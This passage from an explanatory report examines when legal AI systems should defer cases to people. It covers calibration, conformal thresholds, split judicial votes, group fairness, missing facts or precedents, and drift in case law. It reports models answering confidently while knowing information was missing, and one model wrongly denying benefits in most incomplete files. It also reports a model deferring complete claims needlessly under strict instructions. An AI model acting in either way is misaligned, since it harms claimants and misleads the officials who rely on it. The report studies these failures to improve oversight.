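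In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026), who works at the legal-AI company JudicialMind, added newer models to the comparison. The study compared how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a simple program that weighs words and two-word phrases without understanding them could predict whether the court had found at least one violation. The language models scored 200 cases, half with a violation and half without.

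On those 200 cases, GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 0.85, Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.83 and the word-count program had 0.84. With so few cases, each figure could be off by about 0.05, so this was a tie. That is surprising, because language models are much better at reading. Perhaps the court's wording reveals enough about the outcome for a word count to predict it. If so, the tie is weak evidence of how the three would compare on raw case files.

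Saka mainly set out to test a popular method in legal AI, in which the model scores each paragraph of the facts and formulas for weighing evidence then combine the scores. The method didn't improve the AUROC, and it made calibration much worse. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.46 for Claude and from 0.21 to 0.46 for GPT-5.5.

In one case, a man's paternity claim had failed in his national courts because it was brought too late, and the Strasbourg court found a violation. Claude put the chance of a violation at 70% and gave the nine paragraphs scores between 0.56 and 0.97, all leaning towards a violation. But the formula for combining the scores started from the fact that the court finds a violation in 89.8% of cases, and it treated the five paragraphs that scored below 0.898 as evidence against one. The combined probability was 12%, whereas a plain average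 of the nine scores would have given 79%.

Saka argues that the combined scores are still better for deciding what to defer. With a 90% conformal target, Claude alone sent a person about 68% of the cases it would have got wrong, while Claude with the combined scores sent 87%. But the combined version cleared only about 21% of cases, compared with 51% for Claude alone, and a system that defers more will generally catch more errors. Dividing Saka's figures for uncaught errors by the share of cases cleared shows that about 22% of the cases cleared by the combined version were wrong, compared with about 14% for Claude alone. Also, when a case fits neither outcome, Saka's conformal step fills the empty set with the likelier one, so the case is cleared.

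The study's headline result comes from a tuned version that drops the worst of the formulas, corrects the calibration and sets a separate threshold for each outcome. Across all 1,000 cases, this version was right in 96.8% of those it cleared and referred to a person 96.3% of those it would have got wrong. Only the word-count program scored all 1,000, so these figures apply to that program, not to Claude or GPT-5.5.

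The tuned version cleared just 14% of the cases. Out of 1,000, it would clear about 140, get four or five of those wrong, and leave about 860 for people. Deferring 86% of cases at random would catch about 86% of the errors, so catching 96.3% of them is a real improvement, but a smaller one than it looks.

The accuracy figure should also be compared with a simple baseline. Someone who predicted a violation every time would have been right in 89.8% of the 1,000 cases, without software or deferrals. The tuned version was right in 96.8%, but only of the 140 cases it cleared. If the court found a violation in nearly all of those, always predicting one would have done about as well. The untuned version cleared 29% of the cases and was right in 85.9% of them, which is lower than the 89.8% from always predicting a violation across all 1,000.

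The tuning was meant to keep errors below a set limit for each outcome, with no more than a 5% chance of failure. Over 200 random splits of the data, errors exceeded the limit in 1.5% of splits for violations but in 46% for cases with no violation. Each half of the data held only about 50 cases with no violation, too few to support a reliable guarantee. The debt court would have the same problem because most of its claims succeed. Cases where the defendant owes nothing are rare, and a guarantee would matter most for them.

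A smaller study found an even narrower gap between a language model and a constant guess. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 recent free-expression cases. It was right in 77 to 82 percent of them, depending on the instructions, while always predicting a violation would have been right in 77 percent. When the instructions included a legal expert's step-by-step method, law students rated the model's reasoning higher, at 4.45 out of 5 instead of 3.95, but it got one more case wrong. One case out of 22 means very little, but the study doesn't support deciding that a case needs no human review because the model's analysis looks thorough.

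### Cases on which judges disagree

All these studies count a prediction as correct if it matches the court's decision. In some cases the judges were divided, and it would be reassuring if the software reported lower confidence in its predictions for those cases.

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, used the Strasbourg judges' votes to compare how well a language model trained on legal text predicted split and unanimous decisions. They counted each alleged breach of a Convention article separately, which gave 17,604 decisions, about 7% of them split. The model's F1 score, which falls with both missed violations and false ones, was 53.7 out of 100 on the split decisions and 69.3 on the unanimous ones. By a separate measure, the facts also helped the model less in reaching the right answer on the split decisions.

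So the divided cases were harder for the model as a group. Among them, though, difficulty had almost no relationship to how evenly the judges had split. The correlation was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero with 112 test decisions. A case with one dissent among seven judges was about as hard for the model as one decided by a single vote.

Better calibration didn't fix this. Xu and colleagues applied a standard correction that shrinks all of a model's probabilities towards the middle, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about 24 points to 3. The corrected probabilities were closer to the judges' votes in split cases but further from them in unanimous ones, because the correction had lowered the model's confidence in every case. Training the model on the votes barely helped. Well-calibrated software could therefore still be a poor guide to which cases a court's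 judges would disagree on.

Agreement among several models isn't a safe reason to skip human review. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three language models on American appeals where the judges had split. Two picked the winning party slightly more than half the time and the third did worse, roughly as expected for such close cases. But the models agreed with each other more often than with the court. One possible reason is that all three worked from the same five-paragraph summaries, which may have tilted each case towards one side. A rule that skipped human review whenever all three models agreed would have skipped it for many of these cases.

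Chow's rule has the odd result that software may never defer cases on which judges are closely divided. Suppose seven judges would split 4 to 3, and the software defers to one of them chosen at random. That judge has a 43% chance of disagreeing with the majority. If a review is counted as one-tenth as bad as a wrong decision, the rule has the software defer only when its confidence is below a threshold of 1 − 0.10 − 0.43 = 0.47. But with two possible outcomes, its confidence in the likelier one is never below 0.50, so it would never defer. On a 6 to 1 split, the threshold rises to about 0.76.

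Most people would not accept software deciding the most finely balanced cases alone, even where a judge would do little better than chance. They probably want someone who can answer for the decision, and Chow's rule does not account for that. A court that agrees needs a separate rule for close cases.

Xu and colleagues also found that the judges' votes divided more evenly when the court regarded the applicant as vulnerable, though they could test this only in cases about torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. They suggest that vulnerable applicants' cases raise social and political questions without clear precedents, and that the judges may disagree about who counts as vulnerable. If the pattern holds elsewhere, some vulnerable people's cases will also be legally uncertain, but software that doesn't register the judges' disagreement can't be relied on to defer those cases to a person.

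### Unequal results for different groups

A confidence threshold can raise a system's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for some groups of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five collections of photographs, X-rays and text, none of which involved legal tasks. They divided the examples in each collection into groups and raised the threshold step by step. Average accuracy always rose, but accuracy for the worst-off group often lagged behind, and in one collection it fell.

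The mildest result came from a task in which the model classified how one sentence relates to another. With no deferral, it was right 65% of the time for the group with the lowest accuracy and 77% for the next lowest. When it answered only the half of the questions on which its confidence was highest, accuracy rose to 75% and 95%, but the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20.

Patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays can learn to detect the tube as a shortcut. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube yet, who most need a diagnosis. If the model misses them with high confidence, a rule that defers only when confidence is low won't send their cases to a person.

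The debt court's software could easily learn a shortcut of its own, because claims that nobody answers nearly always succeed. Suppose 100 defendants have a good defence but never reply. The software predicts 40 of these cases correctly and 60 incorrectly, but only 10 of the correct predictions reach the 90% threshold, compared with 30 of the incorrect ones. Accuracy for this group therefore falls from 40% without deferral to 25% among cleared claims. Yet the overall error rate is only 3%, because those 30 wrong orders are among just 210 errors in the 7,000 claims the court clears.

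Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this. They give every prediction a margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. Raising the threshold removes the predictions with margins near zero. Suppose a group's margins form a symmetrical hump that meets a mild condition on its shape. The group's accuracy will then rise with the threshold if it started above 50%. If it started below 50%, it will fall, because the predictions that remain are mostly confident mistakes.

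Before adding the threshold, they retrained the model to do as well as possible on whichever group it was worst at. Deferral then helped the worst-off groups in every collection, although small gaps remained in two. This method requires training data that records who belongs to which group.

The opposite complaint is that software defers too often in cases involving some groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines this under UK law, using hypothetical systems for granting loans and predicting reoffending. Software tends to be less certain about people from groups that were rare in its training data. If it withholds its prediction whenever it is unsure, these people wait longer and depend more on the judgment of individual officials. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though the certainty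 threshold is the same for everyone.

One proposal is to show the official every prediction, with a yellow warning on the uncertain ones, instead of withholding uncertain predictions. Its proponents consider this legally safer but accept that nobody knows whether it leads to better decisions. Officials may accept the suggestion despite the warning, in the cases where it is least reliable. The approach also makes less sense where software decides cases by itself. In the debt court, a deferred case goes to a judge, which many defendants would prefer even if it took longer.

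Deferral can also make software fairer. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites work by Schreuder and Chzhen showing that software can't always meet certain standards of fairness if it has to decide every case. The paper proposes a method for small groups, whose cases ordinary confidence thresholds defer too often. When there is little data on a group, the method also uses data from larger groups that include it, and it defers only where the evidence rules out every consistent prediction.

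The simple conformal prediction method that Angelopoulos and Bates describe tends to miss its target for difficult groups and exceed it for easy ones. Setting a separate threshold for each group corrects this if there are enough past cases from each. But equal guarantees don't necessarily lead to equal results when people use the prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) gave people prediction sets to help them with several tasks. In one, their accuracy improved most on younger people, for whom the model was already most accurate. It improved less on older people and those of unknown age, and sometimes got worse when the sets were designed to equalise the guarantee across groups.

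Retraining for the worst-off group and setting thresholds by group both depend on knowing who is in which group. A court is much more likely to have a defendant's date of birth on file than a diagnosis. Without diagnoses, it can't work out the error rate for defendants with severe depression or set a separate threshold for them.

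## Deferring when facts or legal authority are missing

A well-calibrated confidence score doesn't show whether a file contains enough to decide the case. Suppose 95% of undefended claims in the invented debt court succeed, and one arrives without proof that the papers reached the defendant. The software may put the chance of a grant at 95%. That may be accurate over many such claims, because in 95 out of 100 the proof turns up and the lender wins. But the court can't make the order until it has the proof. Raising the threshold to 97% would stop this claim along with thousands of complete ones, without identifying the missing proof.

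Researchers define "enough" evidence differently. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, count evidence as sufficient if the model is likely to answer correctly from it, even when something is missing. They gave models the same medical cases and general-knowledge questions with different pieces of evidence removed, and recorded how often the answers were right. They then trained each model to predict that rate before answering, which cut the squared error of its predictions by up to 60%. This definition suits medicine, where a good guess from partial evidence can help the patient, better than it suits a court, where correctly guessing that the defendant received the papers doesn't prove it. Afane and colleagues take the legal view that procedure requires more fact-finding when the evidence falls short, however good the guess would have been.

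### The pay cut, fact by fact

In the paper's example of a worker who quit after a pay cut, such a check would show that the file only partly covers each of the two requirements in Colorado's guidance.

| Requirement | Facts in the file | Facts still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The pay cut was unreasonable | Permanent cut from $35 to $25 an hour; local rate of $32 to $38; employer cites its budget | Whether the cut applied to everyone doing the same work; whether others in that position accepted it; the employer's finances; economic conditions |
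| The worker objected and did not accept the new terms | Worker quit within a week of the cut | Whether the worker objected |

Filling these gaps by inference could lead to the wrong conclusion. The cut looks unreasonable because the new rate is well below the local one, but it may look different if the whole department took it to keep the firm open. Quitting within a week looks like an objection, though the worker may have accepted the new rate and then left for some other reason.

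Every file omits something, so the software has to work out which omissions could change the result. Under the guidance, losing overtime or extra pay for shifts isn't unreasonable unless the employer had guaranteed it. The file doesn't mention overtime, but that omission doesn't matter because the employer cut the basic rate.

### Four systems on 250 questions

Afane and colleagues worked with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, which gave them the internal materials it uses to train its officials. They used these to write 250 questions about unemployment insurance, mostly on whether a particular worker qualified. In 56% of the questions, they withheld one to four facts that an official would need, so the right answer was "inconclusive".

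They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents. Each system received the same statutes and official guidance. The table gives the share of correct answers, first with ordinary instructions and then with stricter ones.

| System | Complete, ordinary | Incomplete, ordinary | Complete, stricter | Incomplete, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
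| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not reported | not reported |

With ordinary instructions, the four systems averaged 15% on the incomplete questions. They did worst when only one fact was missing. GPT 5.2 detected the problem in 70% of the cases with four missing facts, while Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM detected it in only 7% of the cases with one.

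The mistakes also differed in direction. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases (68%), although none of those files contained a fact that disqualified the worker.

The ordinary instructions partly explain the low scores. They told the systems to "provide clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph", and a model that follows them will tend to pick a side. A hurried official might well type something similar, so the result is still a fair warning about casual use, but it is weaker evidence of what the models can do.

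The stricter instructions told the models to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing, to name what was missing, and not to assume facts. But the instructions also told the models to assume that the worker was available for work, because otherwise a model could have called almost any file incomplete. All three models that received these instructions improved on the incomplete cases. GPT 5.2 improved most, from 30% to 90%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. Some people would have waited while the agency looked for information it already had.

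This trade-off between deciding and deferring isn't inevitable, since Sonnet 4.5 got better at both, though it still missed more than half of the incomplete cases. More elaborate prompting didn't remove the trade-off for GPT 5.2. Afane and colleagues tried five established techniques, including having the model reason step by step, criticise its own answer, or debate with copies of itself. These scored between 49% and 64% on incomplete cases, compared with 90% for the stricter instructions alone. Adding an explicit search for gaps raised these scores to between 84% and 96%, but lowered accuracy on complete cases to between 50% and 74%.

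### Why models answer anyway

One likely cause is that training rewards models for answering. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight and the weight isn't given. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even though the training made them better at questions that did have answers. Their reasoning often mentioned that something was missing, but they gave a definite answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct final answers biased the models towards giving one.

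The models in that study are now old, but work from 2026 found the same weakness in newer ones. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with versions without reasoning training and with 83 people. The reasoning models were worse than the people at declining tasks that lacked necessary information. They also had a wider gap than the other versions between how well they answered complete tasks and how well they declined incomplete ones. They usually identified the missing information in the first quarter of their reasoning, but continued reasoning.

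A model can notice that a question lacks necessary information and still answer it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured noticing and declining separately. A small version of the DeepSeek-R1 model noted the missing information in 45% of incomplete questions but declined to answer only 19%. The researchers then trained it to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. The trained model noted the gap in 89% of incomplete questions and declined nearly all of those. Its accuracy on complete questions fell from 92% to 87%, a much smaller trade-off than the one in Colorado.

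The same mismatch appears inside the models. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of five models as they worked through maths problems. By the end of the reasoning, most classifiers could tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones more than 80% of the time. Yet four of the five models declined fewer than half of the unsolvable problems, even when the instructions allowed them to reply "I don't know".

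Training can help a model abstain when information is missing, without making it much worse at answering. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for working out early whether anything was missing and then stopping. This improved their abstention by 14.7% on average, and they kept their ability to answer. But these were small open models, and much of the evidence comes from maths problems with a number removed, where it is easier to identify what is missing than in a claim for benefits.

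### A checklist before the decision

A court that buys a commercial model usually can't retrain it, but it can make the model check for gaps before deciding. Afane and colleagues' method, Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists (SPEC), retrieves the relevant law and guidance and then runs the model in three stages:

1. **Extract the requirements.** The model lists what the statutes, guidance and case law require, without assessing the claim.
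2. **Match the facts.** It marks each requirement as satisfied, quoting the passage that satisfies it, or as unaddressed. It then judges whether each unaddressed item is critical. If the worker and the employer contradict each other on a point that would decide the claim, that counts as a critical gap.
3. **Supervise.** It reviews both earlier stages and can overturn them. It considers whether the stated facts reasonably imply a missing one, and whether the gap could really change the outcome.

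If no critical gap remains, the model decides the claim. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the information it needs. In the pay-cut case, the first stage should list the worker's objection as a requirement, and the second should mark it as unaddressed. The third must then decide whether quitting within a week is enough to infer an objection.

With Sonnet 4.5, SPEC scored 89% on both complete and incomplete cases. The same model had scored 8% on incomplete cases with ordinary instructions and 44% with stricter ones. Afane and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by merging stages or by using fixed instructions instead of writing new ones for each question, as the full method does.

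| Version | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 89% | 89% |
| Extraction merged with matching | 85% | 73% |
| Matching merged with supervision | 85% | 70% |
| All three stages in one | 83% | 75% |
| Same stages, fixed instructions | 86% | 83% |

Merging the supervisor into the matching stage reduced performance the most, but with 139 incomplete cases the differences between 70%, 73% and 75% could be chance. The drop from 89% is too large to be chance. Even the single-stage version did far better than the stricter instructions had with the same model, so much of the gain seems to come from making the model write the checklist at all.

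The idea is older than language models. Legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s had a slot for each required fact and stopped when one was empty. Fixed rules don't guarantee this caution, as Michigan's showed. The expert systems never spread widely because experts had to translate every provision into rules by hand. A language model can list the required facts itself if somebody has written down what the law requires in enough detail. Colorado's guidance does this unusually well. The first stage would be much harder in a field of law without such a guide.

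The test also favours the method because the same researchers built both from the same guidance. They created the gaps by deleting facts, so the gaps are clearer than those in most real files. A real employer might write that the worker "seemed fine with it", and an official would have to decide whether that counts as evidence about an objection. SPEC treats any uncontradicted statement as established, which is safe in an invented case but not always in a real one. The results also depended on the model. Even with the checklist, Gemini 3 leaned towards deciding and GPT 5.2 towards deferring, and the developers have since released newer models.

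How useful 89% would be also depends on how many claims are incomplete. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), eight Colorado officials worked through old claims from people who had quit their jobs and sought more information in 87% of them. Afane and colleagues infer that SPEC's advantage would probably be larger on real claims than in their test. That is true against ordinary instructions but not against GPT 5.2 with the stricter ones. If 870 of 1,000 claims were incomplete, SPEC would handle 890 correctly, GPT 5.2 would handle about 871, and a program that called every claim inconclusive would handle 870.

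By the same arithmetic, SPEC would wrongly decide about 96 of the 870 incomplete claims and correctly decide about 116 of the 130 complete ones. Its selective risk would be worryingly high, because it should have held back nearly half of the claims it cleared. The real share might be lower, since officials sometimes ask about claims they could have decided anyway, and the sample didn't represent the whole caseload. But a court or agency with mostly incomplete files can't rely on accuracy figures from a test in which about half the files are complete.

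### When no precedent fits

Legal authority can be missing as well as facts, as when a draft ruling needs a precedent for some point but the available cases only deal with something similar. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public database that by October 2026 listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it didn't support, an error that can't be caught by checking that the case exists.

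Demir tested whether models detect when the right authority is missing. The test uses CaseHOLD, a collection of passages from American judgments in which a court cites an earlier case and summarises its holding (what the earlier court decided). CaseHOLD hides the summary and offers five possible holdings, one of them correct. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 passages replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

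In one of these passages, a court declined to devise a remedy that looked fairer in hindsight. When the correct holding was missing from the choices, all six language models in the test chose a holding about claims and remedies pursued too late. That holding sounds relevant, but the court had cited the case for a different point.

The test also included four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The company TypeSafe released the first of these, Jev, in September 2026.

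| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was correct | Chose "none" when a holding was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Language | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Language | 65.1% | 7.7% |
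| GPT-6 Luna | Language | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev picked a wrong holding least often, but it also rejected about a quarter of the correct ones. The decision format doesn't seem to make a model much better at noticing when no holding is correct. OpenAI's decision version of GPT-6 Luna was only about six points better at this than the ordinary version, and it rejected more correct holdings. Gemini did better than any of the decision models would have at the same rate of needless abstention.

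A decision model gives a probability for "none" at a very low price, and the user can adjust the threshold applied to it. On the original test, where the correct holding is always present, pplx-decider matched Gemini's accuracy at about 1/55 of the cost.

That makes it affordable to check every answer twice. On its own, Gemini cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of passages. When Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider agreed, the rate fell to 9.4%. But a person then had to look at 12.7% of passages even though the correct holding was there, up from 3.0%.

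Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on the same ratio as in Chow's rule. If a wrong citation is no worse than an unnecessary review, a cheap decision model alone does nearly as well as any combination. If it is ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the passages to a person and reduces wrong citations to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no study that has measured the real ratio in legal research.

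A simpler idea is to ask the language model how confident it is. In a pilot on 1,000 passages, Demir had GPT-6 Luna give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. It picked a holding in 60% of the passages that had no correct one, and its average confidence in those wrong picks was 91%. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models. But rejecting every answer below 90% confidence reduced the wrong picks to about the same level as using a decision model to veto answers. A court would need passages with known answers to find such a threshold.

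All ten models cost less than a dollar per 1,000 questions, and the language models ran with little or no reasoning, so stronger models might do better. Authority can also be missing in ways other than a holding being replaced with a similar one. The right case may exist but come from another jurisdiction, or a later court may have overruled it. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training AI models, describes a test in which a user directly orders a draft that relies on an overruled case.

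### Asking the parties

The pay-cut file doesn't show whether the worker objected. An official who received it would have to ask, and software could ask sooner. Asking differs from deferring because the software keeps the case and a party does the extra work instead of a reviewer.

Asking the parties a question works best when one of them knows the missing fact. If a precedent is missing, the AI should refer the case to a person, because a worker without a lawyer probably can't supply it. It should also refer the case if the parties contradict each other, since each side is likely to repeat its account and somebody must then decide whom to believe.

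Good questions matter most for people without lawyers, who often leave out facts they don't realise are important. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models filled such gaps with unstated assumptions 41% of the time. People also hold back facts that hurt their case. *PLawBench* (2026), a set of tests based on legal practice, includes consultations in which the model has to draw out these facts with follow-up questions.

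The first step is to name what is missing. In one example from *Thomson*, a question about a goat that injured two farmhands omits which state's law applies and who owns the goat. The scoring penalises a model more for overlooking a real gap than for listing one that doesn't matter, which is sensible when overlooking a gap could lead to a wrong decision.

A model that can identify missing information may still ask poor questions about it. *LexPilot* (2026) tested models on consultations about Chinese civil cases and required them to ask a question instead of going straight to a verdict. LegalOne-8B, a model built for legal work, did relatively well on another of the benchmark's tasks but was worse than most general models at asking useful questions. Afane and colleagues cite medical research in which models were 11% less accurate when told to ask questions before diagnosing than when they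 diagnosed immediately.

The best evidence on AI-suggested questions in real claims comes from Magesh and colleagues' trial in Colorado. Their tool suggested follow-up topics and drafted questions for the worker or the employer, which the official could edit. Eight officials used it in alternate weeks, and the state's quality reviewers compared the questionnaires without being told which had involved the tool.

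The officials liked the tool, but on average it neither saved time nor improved the questions. Drafting times differed by four seconds, and the typical questionnaire grew from 3.8 questions to 4.3. But two officials wrote better questionnaires with the tool. They had said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and their work without it had been weaker than their colleagues'.

The reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts in 54% of comparisons with the questionnaires the agency had originally sent, and preferred the originals in 31%. But they also preferred the questionnaires officials wrote unaided during the trial over the originals, perhaps because the officials had more time or took more care than usual. They preferred questionnaires that an official had edited over the tool's unedited drafts. The trial therefore supports using software to suggest questions, especially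 to less experienced staff, more strongly than letting it question people on its own.

Magesh and colleagues suggest checking for missing information while someone is still filling in the claim. New Hampshire is working on this stage with Google's Gemini, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). A prompt at that point could avoid weeks of letters, since the person is already there to answer it.

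But in a dispute between two parties, asking for missing information can be unfair. A benefits agency is supposed to find out what happened, whereas a lender suing over a debt normally has to prove its own case. If the account history stops four months early, the lender may deserve to lose. Software that asks for the missing months gives the lender a second chance to prove the claim, and a defendant who never replied gets nothing comparable. SPEC's rule that missing information favours neither side fits an agency that is still gathering facts, but it fits a court less well once the time for evidence has passed, because the law then often specifies who loses when a fact is missing. The court's rules or a judge should decide whether the software asks in such a case.

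Every question also needs a plan in case nobody answers it. If the worker in the pay-cut case never says whether they objected, that fact is still missing, and treating silence as a "no" would repeat Michigan's mistake. When the deadline passes, the software should send the file to an official with the unanswered question attached.

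## Detecting cases unlike those the system learned from

A file can contain every fact and authority needed for a decision and still be unlike anything the software learned from. Engineers call this an **out-of-distribution case**, one that comes from a different population or process than the cases developers used to train and test the system. The debt court's familiarity check should send such a claim to a judge regardless of the software's confidence.

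### What can be new about a case

A legislature can change the law after the software has learned the old rule. In 2018 India amended its law on specific performance, an order to carry out a contract instead of paying damages for breaking it. Judges used to have discretion over making this order, but now they must make it, with some exceptions. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three AI products on 60 questions about Indian contract law. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 20 questions on forming a contract, but only 7 of the 10 on specific performance. Perplexity got 6 of those 10 right and Meta AI got 5.

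Ten questions are too few to measure the drop, and the amended law may be harder. The amendment was about eight years old, so the models' training data probably included it, but John and colleagues suspect that the large number of older judgments outweighed it. Part of the new law is also unsettled, because India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the amendment didn't cover earlier contracts and then recalled that ruling in 2024.

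Courts change the law too, by overruling precedents. The old judgment stays in the training data, along with the cases that followed it. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five language models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that explicitly overruled earlier cases, and asked which cases those were. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 73% of the 236 examples right. Some errors were partial, such as an answer that named only one of the two cases overruled by *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). These models are now more than a year old, but *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) still describes detecting overturned cases automatically as an unsolved research problem. That paper's search tool relies on internal documents and public directives that include alerts about overturned cases.

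A dispute can also be of a new kind. For example, a lender might sue over a loan that the defendant's AI shopping assistant took out without asking. The debt court's AI may have been trained on thousands of loan cases, but none that depended on whether software can bind its user to a contract.

A case may differ from those the system learned from only in how it is written. A defendant might answer a routine claim through machine translation, or in a single ten-page paragraph, and the software may handle the reply badly even though the law is familiar. In the test on overruled cases, GPT-5 was right about 82% of the opinions since 1954 but only 35% of those from before 1882. There were just 17 of these older examples, but Zhang and colleagues think their archaic terms and style contributed to the errors.

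The mix of cases can also change, even if no single case looks unusual. Suppose the debt court's software gets 1% of phone-bill claims wrong and 5% of rent claims. With equal numbers of each, the overall error rate is 3%. If nine claims in ten are about rent, it rises to 4.6%.

| What is new | Does the text look unusual? | Does the right answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| A statute or an overruling | Usually not | Yes |
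| The kind of dispute | Sometimes | Often |
| The litigant's way of writing | Yes | No |
| The mix of cases | Only across many files | No, but the overall error rate can |

A detector that checks only the text is likely to miss changes in the law and to raise false alarms about people who write unusually.

### How much accuracy falls over time

One of the largest measurements comes from Ukraine, where war and martial law abruptly changed the courts' work. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) divides 428,000 civil and commercial decisions into three periods: 2008 to 2013, 2014 to 2021, and 2022 to 2026. Four language models, each trained on one period, were given the facts of decisions from all three and predicted whether the court had granted the claim, dismissed it or granted part of it. The study scored the predictions by macro-F1, the average of the F1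 scores for the three outcomes.

Models trained on the earliest decisions scored 11 to 27 points lower on the latest ones. The largest drop was from 68.2 to 41.0, and random guessing would score roughly 33.

These losses reflect both out-of-date training and the greater difficulty of the latest decisions. When the model that fell to 41.0 learned from 2022–2026 decisions instead, it scored 59.1 on the same test. So about 18 of the 27 points it lost come from out-of-date training and the other 9 from harder cases. By the same calculation, out-of-date training lowered the scores of all four models by 13 to 18 points. On this measure, the two models with extra training on legal text no longer appear to have an advantage. Their total losses were only 11 and 12 points, but they had scored poorly on the early cases.

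The drop was largest for dismissed claims. Ovcharov attributes this to new grounds for dismissal under martial law, which the older training data didn't contain. In a debt court, the equivalent error would be missing a new reason why a defendant doesn't have to pay.

The age of the training data can matter more than the choice of model. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) reports that simpler classifiers lost 27.9 points between the first period and the last, while the best and worst general-purpose models differed by only 12.1 points at predicting outcomes.

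The losses are probably smaller for most courts, which don't go through a war. In *ChronosLex*, Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) trained the same model separately on the older and newer halves of the training data for six classification tasks, based on British and EU legislation and on human rights cases. The newer half gave better results on later documents in all six tasks, by 0.3 to 5.3 points of macro-F1. Using both halves worked better still, so old cases are worth keeping.

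Search software also performs worse over time. *ECtHR-PCR* (2024) tested tools that find relevant precedents for human rights cases from 2018 to 2022. The neural search models did worse on cases from the later years, when more of the citations were to judgments missing from their training data, while keyword search declined less.

Retraining can recover much of the loss. Training two of Ovcharov's models on the three periods in chronological order raised their scores on the latest decisions by 16.5 and 19 points without lowering their scores on the earliest. But judges need time to issue enough decisions under a new law for retraining, and until then the court needs another way to notice that a case is unfamiliar.

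### Three scores for one claim

Researchers have proposed dozens of detectors, most of them variations on three scores. All three are easy to follow using a single example, such as the lender's $2,400 credit-card claim.

**Highest class probability.** The debt court's classifier first computes a raw number for each outcome, say 3.0 for "grant" and 0.4 for "refuse". It turns these into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to each number and dividing by the total:

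P(grant) = e^3.0 / (e^3.0 + e^0.4) = 20.1 / (20.1 + 1.5) = 0.93

The score is the larger of the two probabilities, here 93%, and a low score counts as a sign that the claim is unfamiliar. The court already uses this figure for its confidence check, so using it to check familiarity too would add nothing. The two probabilities also always add up to 100%, so the classifier's output cannot show that a claim fits neither group.

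**Distance from the training examples.** Before it computes those raw numbers, the classifier converts the file into a long list of other numbers, its internal representation. Call this list z. Let μ_c be the average list for old claims with outcome c. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how widely each number varies among the old claims and which numbers vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

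D² = the smallest value, over all outcomes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

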